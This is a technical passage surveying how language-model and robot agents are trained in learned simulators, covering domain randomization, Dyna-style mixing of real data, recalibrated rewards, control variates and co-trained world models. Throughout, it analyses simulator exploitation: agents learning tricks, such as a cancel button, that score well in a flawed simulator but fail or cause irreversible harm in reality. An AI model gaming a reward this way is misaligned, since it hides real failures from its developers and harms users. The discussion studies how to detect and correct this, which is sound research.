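Long rollouts matter most outside AntMaze. In theory memory is essential, but in practice it makes little difference to walking and running, though it is indispensable in AntMaze. So most of these results support long rollouts more than they support adaptation. A light penalty barely changed the D4RL average, though a penalty raised the score on one set of hopper logs from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues also tuned two other settings for each set of logs by testing in the real environment, so their method still needed real tests without the penalty.

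Long rollouts can also work with pessimism. Ni and colleagues discuss ADM-v2, a concurrent method that runs rollouts for the entire episode and does well with an uncertainty penalty. Its longest rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could hurt when it was weak.

### Deliberately varied simulators

NEUBAY gets its range of plausible environments from an ensemble trained on logs. Roboticists had long been writing the variations by hand, a method called *domain randomization*. They hope that, with enough variety in training, the real world will look like one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimeters. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes this visual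 variation from variation in the dynamics, which is how the simulated world responds to actions.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) did both and automated the choice of ranges. Training began in one simulation calibrated to the real hand. The algorithm then repeatedly set one property, such as friction or gravity, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. The policy had a memory, and the researchers hypothesized that enough variety would force it to learn to adapt, because it could not memorize a separate solution for every simulation.

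In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) modeled the method as training in a simulator that is drawn anew each episode and not revealed to the policy, much as in an epistemic POMDP. They proved that a policy trained this way can come close to the best possible policy over long episodes without any real training data. The proof assumes that one of the simulators matches the real environment, which is a strong assumption when a language model writes the pages.

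Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, urge developers of language-model agents to adopt domain randomization. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested it on agents that call software tools. They altered 199 tasks, each requiring a single correct tool call, in 22 ways based on failures documented in sources such as bug reports from real agent software. Across 21 models, typos and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Decoy tools, most with the same name as the right one, typically lowered it by 10 to 20 points. Misleading names and descriptions lowered it by about 40 points, and errors such as a timeout on the first call by about 30. Larger models did not reliably do better.

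Zhou and colleagues then retrained a small 3-billion-parameter model, replacing about 4,000 clean training examples with disturbed ones. The model was about as accurate on clean tasks as one trained the same way on clean examples. The loss from misleading information fell from 45.0 to 33.1 points. The loss from runtime errors, which they had deliberately left out of the training examples, fell from 31.5 to 23.1. The model gave up less often after an error, which probably explains the improvement. The loss from decoy tools did not change.

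Another of their experiments tested models on tasks with misleading information. The model trained on clean examples scored 18.8 percent. Training on typos, rewording and decoy tools raised this to 23.0 percent, while a training set of the same size that also included misleading information raised it to 30.3 percent. Some robustness carried over from the other variations, but most of the gain came from including misleading information in training.

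Variation protects against simulator exploitation only where the simulators differ. If every simulated shop accepts cancellations after the parcel has left, a policy that relies on this is rewarded in all of them, however much the layout and wording vary. Including a few stricter simulators may not be enough. Suppose the real shop confirms such a cancellation but the parcel still arrives, and the agent never learns of the failure. If one simulator in ten scores this correctly and the rest count it as a success, the cancel button scores 0.9 on average, and the policy still prefers it to the chat, which scores 0.6. A worst-case method would reject the button because of that one simulator.

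A language-model simulator makes variation easy to add. A developer can instruct it to refuse all cancellations after dispatch in half the episodes, without estimating the simulator's uncertainty, but someone has to think of the rule first. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5, a 2025 model, made errors on 13.5 percent of tool calls requested in English and 28.5 percent of those requested in Chinese, often because it filled in values in the user's language. A developer who had varied only the spelling of English requests would not have prepared the agent for this error.

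### Actions that cannot be undone

A pessimist can reply that all of these successes depend on mistakes doing little harm. A bad pull loses one payout, and the agent in the room with four doors can try another door. In the shop, pressing the button first had at least an 80 percent chance of success only because the agent could still use the chat after a refusal. If a failed attempt locks the order, the chat is no longer available, and the worst-case chance of success falls to 50 percent, below the 60 percent from going straight to the chat.

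The theory supports this reply. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time, which is reasonable for a robot arm but false for an agent that can issue a refund or delete a database. They prove that without this assumption, the shortfall from the best policy can grow in proportion to the length of the episode, the fastest rate possible. This is because the agent may find out which environment it is in only by taking the action that ruins the episode.

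Even the persistence that helped in *AgentRobustBench* could do harm on a live site. The benchmark gives full credit for retrying correctly after a timeout, but a real refund may go through even though the confirmation times out, and a retry could then pay the customer twice.

Averaging over environments accounts for such harm if the environments include it. If an action has a 1 percent chance of closing a customer's account, and this is 100 times as bad as a cancellation is good, the expected harm of each attempt equals the benefit of a successful cancellation. The average over 100 simulators reflects this harm if one of them predicts the closure. If none does, neither averaging nor planning for the worst of the 100 will prevent the attempt, but strictly limiting the policy to logged actions still would.

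Ni and colleagues accept part of this argument and suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical. A developer could also let the agent experiment freely with steps that are easy to reverse, such as opening a menu, and penalize only steps that are hard to reverse. The developer would need to know in advance which steps are easy to reverse, and logs may not show this for a button nobody has pressed.

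## Mixing real outcomes into training in a simulator

Uncertainty penalties work only if the uncertainty estimates are accurate, and some researchers prefer to add real outcomes throughout training. These outcomes come from the current policy, so if it relies on an error in the simulator, some of its real attempts will fail. The drawback is that the policy has to try the exploit in reality before training can correct it.

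Real outcomes can also retrain the simulator, but the recent methods described here leave it unchanged and use them only to train the policy.

### Dyna and the share of real data

The idea goes back to Dyna, which Richard Sutton summarized in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991). A Dyna agent applies the same learning rule to real steps and to steps imagined with a learned model. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested the design in a small maze. With 100 imagined steps for each real one, the agent usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip. When Sutton blocked a path that the agents had learned, two of three versions found the longer way round. When he opened a shortcut instead, the only version that found it was one that earned a bonus for actions it had not tried in reality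 for a long time. An agent soon discovers that its model is too optimistic because it runs into the new wall, but it may never discover that its model is too pessimistic unless something makes it check. Dyna also updated its model after every real step, so training the policy on real steps doesn't explain all of the recovery.

Suppose a share w of the training reward comes from the real environment and the rest from the simulator. The policy then maximizes

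w · J(π) + (1 − w) · Ĵ(π) = J(π) + (1 − w) · e(π)

where e(π) is again the simulator's error about the policy. Mixing in real data shrinks the error but doesn't remove it. In the worst case for the half-shipped order, the cancel button works 50 percent of the time, the simulator predicts 100 percent, and the help chat works 60 percent of the time. The mixture values the button at 1 − 0.5w, so the policy prefers it to the chat until real data make up more than 80 percent of the total. With 10 percent real data, the button's value falls only from 1.0 to 0.95.

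Evidence from robot control also favors a large share of real data, at least late in training. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) tested MBPO, the branched-rollout method of Janner and colleagues, on two tasks in which a simulated robot has to stand up, and found that more imagined data in each training batch led to worse final policies. In *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lai, Shen and colleagues (2021) concluded from a theoretical analysis that the real share should rise gradually. They then automated the choice of this share and several other MBPO settings, which improved the method's results significantly and produced a schedule that agreed with the theory. A rising share makes sense because even a rough simulator can teach an untrained policy a lot, while a nearly finished policy has little left to gain in the simulator except by exploiting the simulator's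 errors. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that the learning rule has to be able to use data from older versions of the policy, since that is where stored real data come from.

### Expert demonstrations in DynaWeb

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies Dyna to web agents. It fine-tunes GPT-oss-120b, an open language model, on recorded web sessions. Given a page and an action, the model describes what will change, then uses that description to write the next page. For actions that changed only part of a page, the description matched the recorded change 97 percent of the time. About 36 percent of actions led to a substantially different page, and another language model judged 12 percent of the predictions for those pages completely wrong, or about 4 percent of all steps. If these errors are independent, 20 percent of 5-step rollouts and 36 percent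 of 10-step rollouts contain at least one.

In DynaWeb, the agent was an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already fine-tuned on recorded sessions. Each imagined rollout started from a page drawn at random from such sessions, often from the middle of one, and lasted at most five steps. A language model then assessed whether the agent had completed the task and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Ding and colleagues randomly replaced half of the imagined rollouts with real expert sessions.

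On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, training raised the agent's success rate from 15.8 to 31.0 percent. The best baseline, which learned from real web interaction, reached 26.7 percent. On the live websites of the WebVoyager benchmark, the agent scored 38.7 percent and the best baseline 32.6 percent, though the paper reports 35.4 percent for the agent in a separate comparison.

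When Ding and colleagues used GPT-oss-120b as the simulator without the fine-tuning, the agent reached only 20.9 percent on WebArena. Rollouts of four to five steps worked best, since shorter ones rarely covered enough of a task and longer ones accumulated errors. Agents trained only on imagined rollouts tended to do worse than the supervised fine-tuning baseline. Agents trained with about 40 percent real data did much better than that baseline, and adding more real data helped little.

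It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from correcting the simulator, because all the real data were expert demonstrations. A demonstration shows only what an expert did, so it can't reveal that a trick fails the way a real attempt by the agent can. In the shop, no expert session includes the unlogged cancel button, so adding more sessions would not reveal that the button fails. It would only make the agent more likely to use the chat, as behavior regularization does. Imitation alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since the starting agent had already learned from recorded sessions of this kind and scored only 15.8 percent. But to separate the two effects, Ding and colleagues would have had to replace the demonstrations with the same number of the agent's own real attempts.

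The success judgments have a similar weakness. Every reward for the agent's own behavior comes from a model that judges simulated pages. If that model marks the cancellation of an already shipped order as a success, nothing in DynaWeb's real data contradicts it.

### Real scores for a tenth of the attempts

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) check the agent's own attempts. Their method, World Model RL (WMRL), trains language models to compete on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The agent writes a program that trains a predictive model, and the score is the model's percentile on the competition's leaderboard, from 0 to 1. Running the programs accounts for most of the training cost, because each one needs its own sandbox with a graphics processor and may run for 20 minutes.

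The simulator is a copy of the language model that the agent started from. It reads the program and predicts what would happen if it ran, using eight prompts that cover problems such as missing files, invalid submissions and weak solutions. Yang and colleagues never fine-tune it. They write its score as

r̂ = r + b + ξ

where r is the true score, b is a systematic bias and ξ is random noise with a mean of zero. Training uses a form of GRPO, with eight groups of eight attempts in each step. For about 10 percent of all groups, and at least one in every step, the sandbox also runs the programs. The resulting pairs of simulated and real scores make two corrections possible.

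*Recalibration* deals with the bias. A standard method called isotonic regression finds the function f that minimizes

Σ (f(r̂) − r)²

among all functions that never decrease. If programs with a simulated score of 0.8 average 0.5 in reality, f lowers 0.8 to about 0.5, and training uses the lower number for groups that the sandbox doesn't run. The correction begins once there are 200 pairs, and the algorithm refits f after every 64 new ones.

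*Inverse-variance weighting* deals with the noise by weighting each of two independent estimates by one over its variance, which is the most precise way to combine them. A real group should therefore count V_sim/V_real times as much as a simulated one, where V is the variance of the update computed from one group. Yang and colleagues estimate this ratio from the squared gap between recalibrated and real scores. It is 2 at the end of a warm-up phase and rises if the gap grows. They cap the ratio at 4, so with one real group in eight, the real data get at most 4/(4 + 7), or 36 percent, of the total weight. Most of the update therefore still comes from the simulator, although they argue that the real groups would dominate the training if the simulator were very unreliable.

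They also prove two convergence bounds. Let J* be the highest value any policy can reach, π_N the policy after N training steps, and η the size of each step. With simulated scores only,

J* − E[J(π_N)] ≤ (1 − ημ/4)ᴺ Δ + O(M²B²) + O(ηV_sim)

and with both corrections, with high probability,

J* − E[J(π_N)] ≤ (1 − ημ/4)ᴺ Δ + Õ(M²B²/(1 + N/N₀)) + O(ηV_sim/(1 + V_sim/V_real))

Δ is the initial shortfall, B is the largest bias, and M limits how strongly a single attempt can change the policy. μ comes from an assumption that training can't get stuck at a policy worse than the best one, and N₀ measures how long the recalibration takes to learn. O and Õ leave out constants, and Õ also leaves out logarithms. The first term shrinks with training in both cases. The B² term stays the same size however long training lasts when only simulated scores are used, but it falls toward zero with WMRL, which also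 has a smaller variance term.

The table shows the average leaderboard percentiles of agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on competitions they had not trained on. All the mixtures use the same proportion of real scores.

| Training | 4B: GPU-hours | 4B: MLE-Dojo | 4B: DSBench | 9B: GPU-hours | 9B: MLE-Dojo | 9B: DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.3 | 17.1 | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
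| Real scores only | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 | 1174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Simulated scores only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Plain mixture | – | 13.5 | 25.3 | – | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Mixture with weighting | – | 14.9 | 26.2 | – | 18.0 | 31.2 |
| Mixture with recalibration | – | 15.7 | 28.1 | – | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| Mixture with both (WMRL) | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Simulated scores alone gave about 70 percent of the improvement on MLE-Dojo that real scores gave. This is much better than the result of DynaWeb's purely simulated training, perhaps because the simulator mostly judges a finished program instead of writing a chain of pages. Some projects do without access to the real environment entirely. In Simia, which Li and colleagues describe in their survey, a language model plays the user, the agent and the environment, and produces over 90,000 steps from a handful of real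 examples.

Mixing in real scores without any correction recovered only 0.6 of the 2.3 points that the 4B agent lost on MLE-Dojo when training left out real execution. This mixture scored lower than training on real scores in every column. Recalibration helped more than weighting did.

WMRL even outperformed training on real scores alone. The theory doesn't predict this, and the results include no measure of spread across training runs, so the advantage may be chance. The two-thirds saving in computing time is much more convincing. Yang and colleagues did not compare WMRL with an uncertainty penalty, nor did Ding and colleagues compare DynaWeb with one, so their results don't test the claim that real outcomes protect better than error estimates. All the WMRL runs also included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, four times the larger of the two coefficients that Pu and colleagues used.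 This penalty, rather than the real scores, may have prevented some exploits.

A second experiment applied WMRL to a robot arm. Success rates were 37.4 percent before reinforcement learning, 38.3 percent after training on real outcomes, 39.2 percent with a learned model's progress scores, and 41.2 percent with both plus the corrections. An ordinary physics simulator produced all the movements, and the learned model only scored them, so the experiment tests whether real outcomes can correct a learned reward but doesn't test learned dynamics.

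### When the simulator ranks the wrong plan first

WMRL's guarantee depends on the assumption, stated in the paper's appendix, that the bias is a function of the true score alone and that a better attempt never has a lower average simulated score than a worse one. In simulator exploitation, worse attempts get higher simulated scores than better ones, so the theorem excludes the problem by assumption. Recalibration has the same limit in practice, because a function that never decreases can't reverse the order of two scores.

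Suppose the simulated shop gives the help chat a score of 0.6, which is correct, and gives 0.9 to a trick that really deserves 0.1. The real checks so far include 90 chat attempts and 10 attempts with the trick. The most accurate correction would leave 0.6 alone and lower 0.9 to 0.1, but then f would decrease. Isotonic regression instead gives both scores their joint average:

f(0.6) = f(0.9) = (90 · 0.6 + 10 · 0.1)/100 = 0.55

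The trick no longer has an advantage in the simulated groups, but it still ties with honest work, so only the real groups discourage it. In those, the chat earns 0.6 and the trick 0.1.

A tie is also the best case. Suppose the algorithm has already collected 1,000 pairs from honest attempts that score 0.9 both in the simulator and in reality. After 100 real checks of the trick, f(0.9) is (1000 · 0.9 + 100 · 0.1)/1100, or about 0.83, and the trick still outscores the chat. Yang and colleagues fit f to every pair collected so far, so a long record of honest work delays the correction. Dropping the rule that f can't decrease wouldn't help here either, because honest work and the trick have the same simulated score.

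*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) defines a reward as calibrated if about 80 percent of the responses that score 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores, and if this stays true as the policy changes. Recalibration can satisfy the first condition on the attempts collected so far. But if a growing share of the attempts that score 0.9 are tricks, the old average for that score is no longer accurate.

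In the cancellation task, the simulator reports only success or failure, so recalibration can correct even less. It can only assign one value to every reported success and another to every reported failure, which changes the size of the updates but not which attempts they favor. If reported successes do worse in reality than reported failures, f gives both the same value and the simulated groups have no effect on the policy. A more useful correction would depend on what the agent did, for example by estimating the simulator's error separately for orders that have already shipped.

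Collecting pairs is harder in the shop too. A Kaggle program stays the same whether a language model or a sandbox scores it, but a shopping session depends on the pages the agent sees, because it chooses each click after reading the previous page. If the simulator invented a link on page three, nobody can replay the session on the real site past that point. The agent could start again on the real site, but then the simulated and real scores would belong to different sessions.

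### Using the simulator only to reduce noise

Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the simulator a smaller role. They run the policy in both environments from the same starting state, with the same random draws for choosing actions, and compute

Z = X_real + c · (X_sim − μ_sim)

X is what one rollout contributes to the policy update, and μ_sim is the average contribution over many additional simulated rollouts. The term in brackets averages to zero, so on average Z equals the real contribution, however wrong the simulator is. The simulator only reduces noise. For example, if the simulated rollout did better than usual, the matching real one was probably lucky too, and the formula subtracts some of that luck.

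The same arithmetic works for a success rate. Suppose the simulator reports success in 90 percent of 1,000 attempts, and the shop checks 100 of them at random. Of those 100, the simulator had reported 90 as successes, but only 50 really succeeded. With c = −1, the corrected estimate is 50 − (90 − 90), or 50 percent. The calculation assumes nothing about the order of the scores.

With the best choice of c, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times the variance from the real rollouts alone, where ρ is the correlation between the matched contributions. At ρ = 0.9 the variance falls to 19 percent, so each real rollout reduces it as much as about five would without the simulator. At ρ = 0.5 the variance falls only to 75 percent, and each real rollout is equivalent to 1.3. Cutting the real rollouts by nine tenths, as WMRL does, without increasing the variance would require a correlation of about 0.95.

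Liu and colleagues tested the method on robot-control tasks with little data from the target environment, which was also a physics program. When the two environments differed mildly or moderately and the simulated data did no harm, only their method, of those compared, consistently beat training on target data alone. When the simulated data were harmful, its performance fell the least. Competing methods sometimes scored higher but could fail much more severely. The method could work even when the simulator's reward was the true reward with its sign reversed, because c can change sign too. In that case, WMRL's recalibration would produce a flat line, and the policy would learn nothing from the simulator.

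The method needs closely matched real and simulated rollouts, so the simulator has to start from recorded real states. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a follow-up, keeps this requirement. A language-model agent can reuse its random draws when choosing words. But if the simulated page is worded differently from the real one, the agent may choose a different click, and the correlation between the two rollouts can fall quickly. The method gives the best protection against exploitation, but it may save few real attempts in long web tasks.

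### Which attempts to check

A developer who can make only a limited number of real checks could check random attempts, those where the simulator is least certain, or those with the highest simulated scores. The closest evidence comes from *When Self-Belief Misleads*, in which Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems without a simulator. They treated the most common answer among several attempts as correct, and supplied the true answer for 20 percent of the problems.

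For a 4-billion-parameter model, the average test score was 32.0 with no true answers and 41.1 with true answers for every problem. With true answers for only 20 percent of the problems, choosing those problems at random gave 32.2, and choosing the ones with the most varied answers gave 31.5. The best simple rule, which gave 35.0, was to choose the problems where the true answer would change the training signal most. This rule needs the true answers in advance, so Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the size of the change. Their full method scored 37.1, but some of the gain came from also discarding problems with doubtful answers. For the smallest model, the simple rule did not help.

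Uncertainty is a poor guide to which attempts to check against real outcomes, because confident mistakes can do the most damage. Suppose seven of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and the eighth is right. Training that rewards agreement will reward the seven and punish the eighth, while the true answer would reverse all eight signals. Uncertainty can also be low when a policy exploits an error in a simulator, so checking only uncertain attempts can miss the same mistakes that an uncertainty penalty misses.

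In a simulator, the highest-scoring attempts are natural ones to check because they influence training most and tend to include exploits. Suppose each training step has 64 attempts, 1 percent of attempts use a trick, and the trick always scores near the top. Checking eight attempts at random would find the trick about once in 12 steps, while checking the eight highest scorers would find it in about every second step. Random checks would find it about as often once it became common, but by then the policy would have already learned it.

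Checking only high scorers never reveals a good plan that the simulator wrongly rejects, like the shortcut in Sutton's maze. It can also rank the best attempt too low. Suppose the simulator adds 0.2 to every score, so that the best attempt in a group gets 0.8 and the others get 0.7. A real check lowers the best one to its true score of 0.6, which puts it below the unchecked attempts. WMRL avoids this ranking error by running every attempt in a chosen group.

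Checking a mixture of random and high-scoring attempts would cover both kinds of error. To keep averages correct, the developer would weight each checked attempt by one over its chance of being selected, so an attempt with a 5 percent chance would count 20 times and one with a 50 percent chance would count twice. None of these studies tried this for training in a simulator.

The right number of checks is equally unsettled. The benefit leveled off at about 40 percent real data in DynaWeb, while WMRL used about 10 percent. These figures aren't comparable, because DynaWeb added demonstrations and WMRL scored the agent's own work. Even at WMRL's share, the shop would have to run eight real attempts per step, or 800 over 100 steps, and each successful one on the live site would cancel an order. The attempts most worth checking may also be the most dangerous to run there, because a high-scoring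 click that no customer has ever made could do something the shop can't undo.

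## Retraining the simulator as the agent learns

DynaWeb and WMRL leave their simulators fixed, so a simulated shop that wrongly accepted a cancellation could accept it again on the next attempt. Other researchers use real outcomes to update both the simulator and the policy, which could remove the error.

### How a fixed simulator goes stale

Distribution shift can get worse during training. As the agent improves, it tries more combinations of clicks that customers rarely made, so a fixed simulator has to extrapolate more often.

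In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this drift. They trained a language model to propose better recipes for training smaller language models. Testing one proposal can take 45 hours on a graphics processor, and testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would cost over $16 million. So they had another language model, GPT-6 Sol, read the results of 100 real experiments and predict how much each new proposal would help.

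The training depends on *advantages*, which measure how far each proposal's score is above or below its group's average. The cosine similarity between predicted and real advantages is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite ones. When the predictor kept the same 100 records throughout, this similarity fell from 0.69 at step 16 to −0.42 at step 128. The share of proposal pairs that the predictor ranked correctly fell from 72 to 37 percent, which is worse than guessing.

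For example, the predictor estimated that one optimizer change would improve a model family called NanoChat by 0.7 to 1.25 on a normalized scale, but the change actually made it worse by 1.46. By step 64, the share of NanoChat proposals containing the change had risen from 30 to 79 percent.

### Collecting data under the current policy

The classical argument for updating the simulator comes from Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They begin with the usual procedure, in which a developer collects data once, fits a simulator and trains a policy in it. If training finds the simulator's best policy π̂, then for any other policy π′

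J(π̂) ≥ J(π′) − ½ · (c(π̂) + c(π′)) · Kε

Here ε is the simulator's average error on the collected data, and K = γR/(1 − γ)², where R is the range of possible rewards in one step. The mismatch factor c(π) is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π takes the action in that state to how often the data contain it.

The factor c(π′) is unavoidable, because no method can be guaranteed to match a policy that depends on states missing from the data. The factor c(π̂) is a larger problem, because π̂ is unknown before training, and training favors policies that visit states where scarce data have made the simulator too optimistic.

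Suppose cancelling a shipped order makes up 0.1 percent of the logged steps and 20 percent of the new policy's steps. The mismatch factor is then at least 200. A simulator that mispredicts all of these steps and no others has an error rate of 0.1 percent on the logs and 20 percent under the new policy.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy in the current simulator.
2. Collect new real steps, half by running that policy and half from an exploration source, such as an expert's demonstrations.
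3. Add them to all the steps from earlier rounds.
4. Refit the simulator to the combined data.

After one round in the shop, cancellations of shipped orders make up about 10 percent of the new data, so the simulator can no longer fit the data well while getting them wrong. The bound becomes

J(π̂) ≥ J(π′) − c(π′) · Kε̄

where π̂ is now the best policy from any round and ε̄ is the average error of the successive simulators on the data that each round adds. The factor c(π̂) has disappeared because half of each round's data comes from the policy that the simulator has just produced. The guarantee doesn't require a perfect simulator to exist. If the procedure fails to find a good policy, no available simulator fits the combined data well, and the developer needs a better kind of model.

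Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with four controls and a state described by 21 numbers. Their method learned to hover with every exploration source they tried, while the one-time procedure did well with only one source in each version of the task. An older method, which also collected data under each new policy but used the expert's demonstrations only in the first round, improved at first and then leveled off. Without continued exploration, data from the new policies can outnumber the demonstrations, and the simulator then fits the new data at the expense of accuracy in states that a better policy would visit.

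### Feeding the agent's real steps back to the simulator

The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) groups WebEvolver, CoMAP, DreamGym and PaW as world models that co-evolve with agents. But they differ in whether the simulator receives new real outcomes and whether the agent trains on simulated pages at all.

In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) updated the simulator in two rounds. In each round, an agent based on Llama-3.3-70B attempted 1,516 tasks on live websites, and the original Llama model judged which attempts had succeeded. They fine-tuned the agent on the successful attempts and fine-tuned another copy of Llama, the simulator, to predict the next page. After the second round, the simulator generated attempts of up to seven steps at tasks the agent had failed. They added the apparent successes to the real ones and trained the final agent on both. The simulated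 data entered training only in this last step, and no later round collected real pages with the final agent to correct what it had learned from the simulator.

On 473 tasks from WebVoyager, the agent's success rate rose from 33.0 to 38.7 percent after the first round of real data, and two more rounds brought no further gain. Adding the simulated attempts raised it to 42.5 percent, compared with 39.0 percent for synthetic attempts made without a simulator. On 53 tasks from another benchmark, the agent completed only two more tasks with the simulated attempts than with the synthetic ones. These comparisons show that simulated data helped, but not whether retraining the simulator did, because no version of the agent trained on pages from an earlier simulator.

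GPT-4o's ratings of the simulated pages give more direct evidence. Between the first and second rounds, the average rating rose from 51 to 73 percent for the first simulated page, stayed at about 45 percent for the third, and rose from 38 to 45 percent for later pages. The simulator was therefore still poor for most pages in a seven-step attempt. Fang and colleagues consider invented pages a minor problem because the agent has to learn flexible actions, not exact pages, which is reasonable if the page invents a headline but not if it invents a refund.

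*COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) updates the simulator throughout training. The agent drafts an action, the simulator predicts the next state, and the agent decides whether to revise the draft. The agent then acts in the real environment, and the simulator trains on the actual result. A second copy of the simulator, which is also given the real next state, provides softer targets by rating each word of the prediction. Early in training, when predictions are poor, the agent often receives the real next state instead of a prediction.

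CoMAP's simulator looks only one step ahead, so a wrong prediction can lead to a bad action but can't produce an entire imagined episode that ends in success. With CoMAP, a 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 60.2 percent success across household, science, shopping and tool-use tasks, compared with 51.5 percent for the best competing method. An 8-billion-parameter agent gained less, going from 69.5 to 72.1 percent.

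The same paper measured how accurately the simulator predicted the changes each action caused, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the smaller model, ordinary fine-tuning scored 45, training on the current agent's transitions scored 76, and adding the softer targets raised this to 85. On the household tasks, freezing the simulator after its initial training lowered the score by 27 percent for the smaller model and 29 percent for the larger one. The paper reports only prediction quality for the frozen simulator, so it is unclear how many of the agent's successes depend on updating the simulator.

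Lin and colleagues' method, LM2LM, updates the simulator by adding real results to its context, without changing its weights. After steps 16, 40 and 64, the researchers ran the current proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results. With about 100 of these experiments in addition to the initial 100, the similarity between predicted and real advantages stayed between 0.50 and 0.71. The share of NanoChat proposals with the harmful optimizer change fell to 8 percent. Lin and colleagues also rescored the proposals from step 96 using only the initial records, and the share of correctly ranked pairs fell from 61 to 46 percent. Because the proposals were the same in both cases, the drop was due to removing the new records.

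The choice of which proposals to run as real experiments mattered a great deal. Running the highest-scoring ones produced a trained model whose proposals improved the smaller models' text prediction by 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte, on average. The improvement was 10.8 with randomly chosen proposals from the current policy, and 14.8 with the same number of extra experiments from a prewritten library and no updates during training. Recent data therefore helped less than old data unless it was aimed at likely overestimates. This is the best evidence so far for checking the highest-scoring attempts, at least when real experiments are scarce.

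### Training one model to act and predict

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, train the agent to predict outcomes but never let it practice on its predictions. Their method, PaW, runs ordinary reinforcement learning in the benchmark environment. Each step already shows what followed the agent's action, so the same model also learns to predict that observation:

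loss = (reinforcement learning loss) + λ · (prediction loss)

Every update uses fresh steps from the current policy. The prediction loss has a weight λ, equal to one minus the ratio of the group's average return to the maximum return, so prediction counts most when the agent is doing badly. The loss gives little weight to words that are almost impossible to predict, such as random product codes, and ignores words the model already predicts with more than 20 percent probability.

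PaW raised a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 70.0 to 77.9 percent on ALFWorld and from 60.6 to 68.6 percent on WebShop, and added about 2 percent to computing time. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the observations so that they no longer matched the actions, the agent scored 72.2 percent on ALFWorld and 61.2 percent on WebShop. Most of the gain therefore came from learning what actions do. A standard prediction loss, which puts more weight on unpredictable words, made the agent perform worse than one with no prediction training.

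*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a model to predict the next state before training it to succeed at tasks. In its method, RWML, the starting agent attempts each training task three to six times, and the researchers keep the real transitions. They then train the model to predict the next state, with a reward of 1 if its prediction is close enough in meaning to the real one, as measured by a separate text-comparison model. Finally, they use ordinary reinforcement learning on task success. Because the prediction data come from the agent before it improved, they can go stale too.

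On ALFWorld, RWML alone raised the success rate from 13.0 to 32.6 percent. Task training after RWML brought it to 87.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for task training alone. On a customer-service benchmark, RWML followed by task training reached 43.7 percent, compared with 38.0 percent for task training alone. Rewarding the model only for using the right format gave almost none of the benefit.

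Neither PaW nor RWML has the agent practice in a simulator, so neither has one to correct. Both avoid simulator exploitation by giving the agent all its task rewards in the benchmark environment, and therefore save little or none of the interaction that a simulator is supposed to replace.

### Growing a simulator from its own output

DreamGym, the system in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, lets an agent practice in a simulator. The simulator looks up similar past steps in a buffer before it writes the next page and the reward. The buffer starts with real recorded steps, but everything added during training comes from the simulator. The simulator also writes harder versions of tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

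The table gives real success rates, averaged over three agents of 3 to 8 billion parameters. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that, unlike GRPO, uses a critic. The last column shows results for agents trained in the simulator and then on 5,000 real steps.

| Benchmark and method | 80,000 real steps | Simulator only | Simulator, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, GRPO | 64.4 | 63.8 | 72.5 |
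| WebShop, PPO | 64.1 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 72.0 | 66.5 | 74.4 |
| ALFWorld, PPO | 67.0 | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| WebArena, GRPO | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| WebArena, PPO | 6.3 | 11.8 | 12.7 |

Training in the simulator alone nearly matches real training on WebShop and falls 5 to 6 points short on ALFWorld. A small amount of real training afterwards (5,000 steps) makes up the difference on both. The added real training helps little on WebArena, where agents trained only on real steps do worst, probably because the benchmark is hard to reset and rarely gives a reward. The 5,000 steps train only the agent, so the gains don't come from a better simulator. The step counts exclude the real recordings used to train the simulator beforehand.

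Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, go further and train the simulator during the process, but for difficulty instead of accuracy. Their simulator writes tasks, along with the means of checking the answers, and receives the reward

exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

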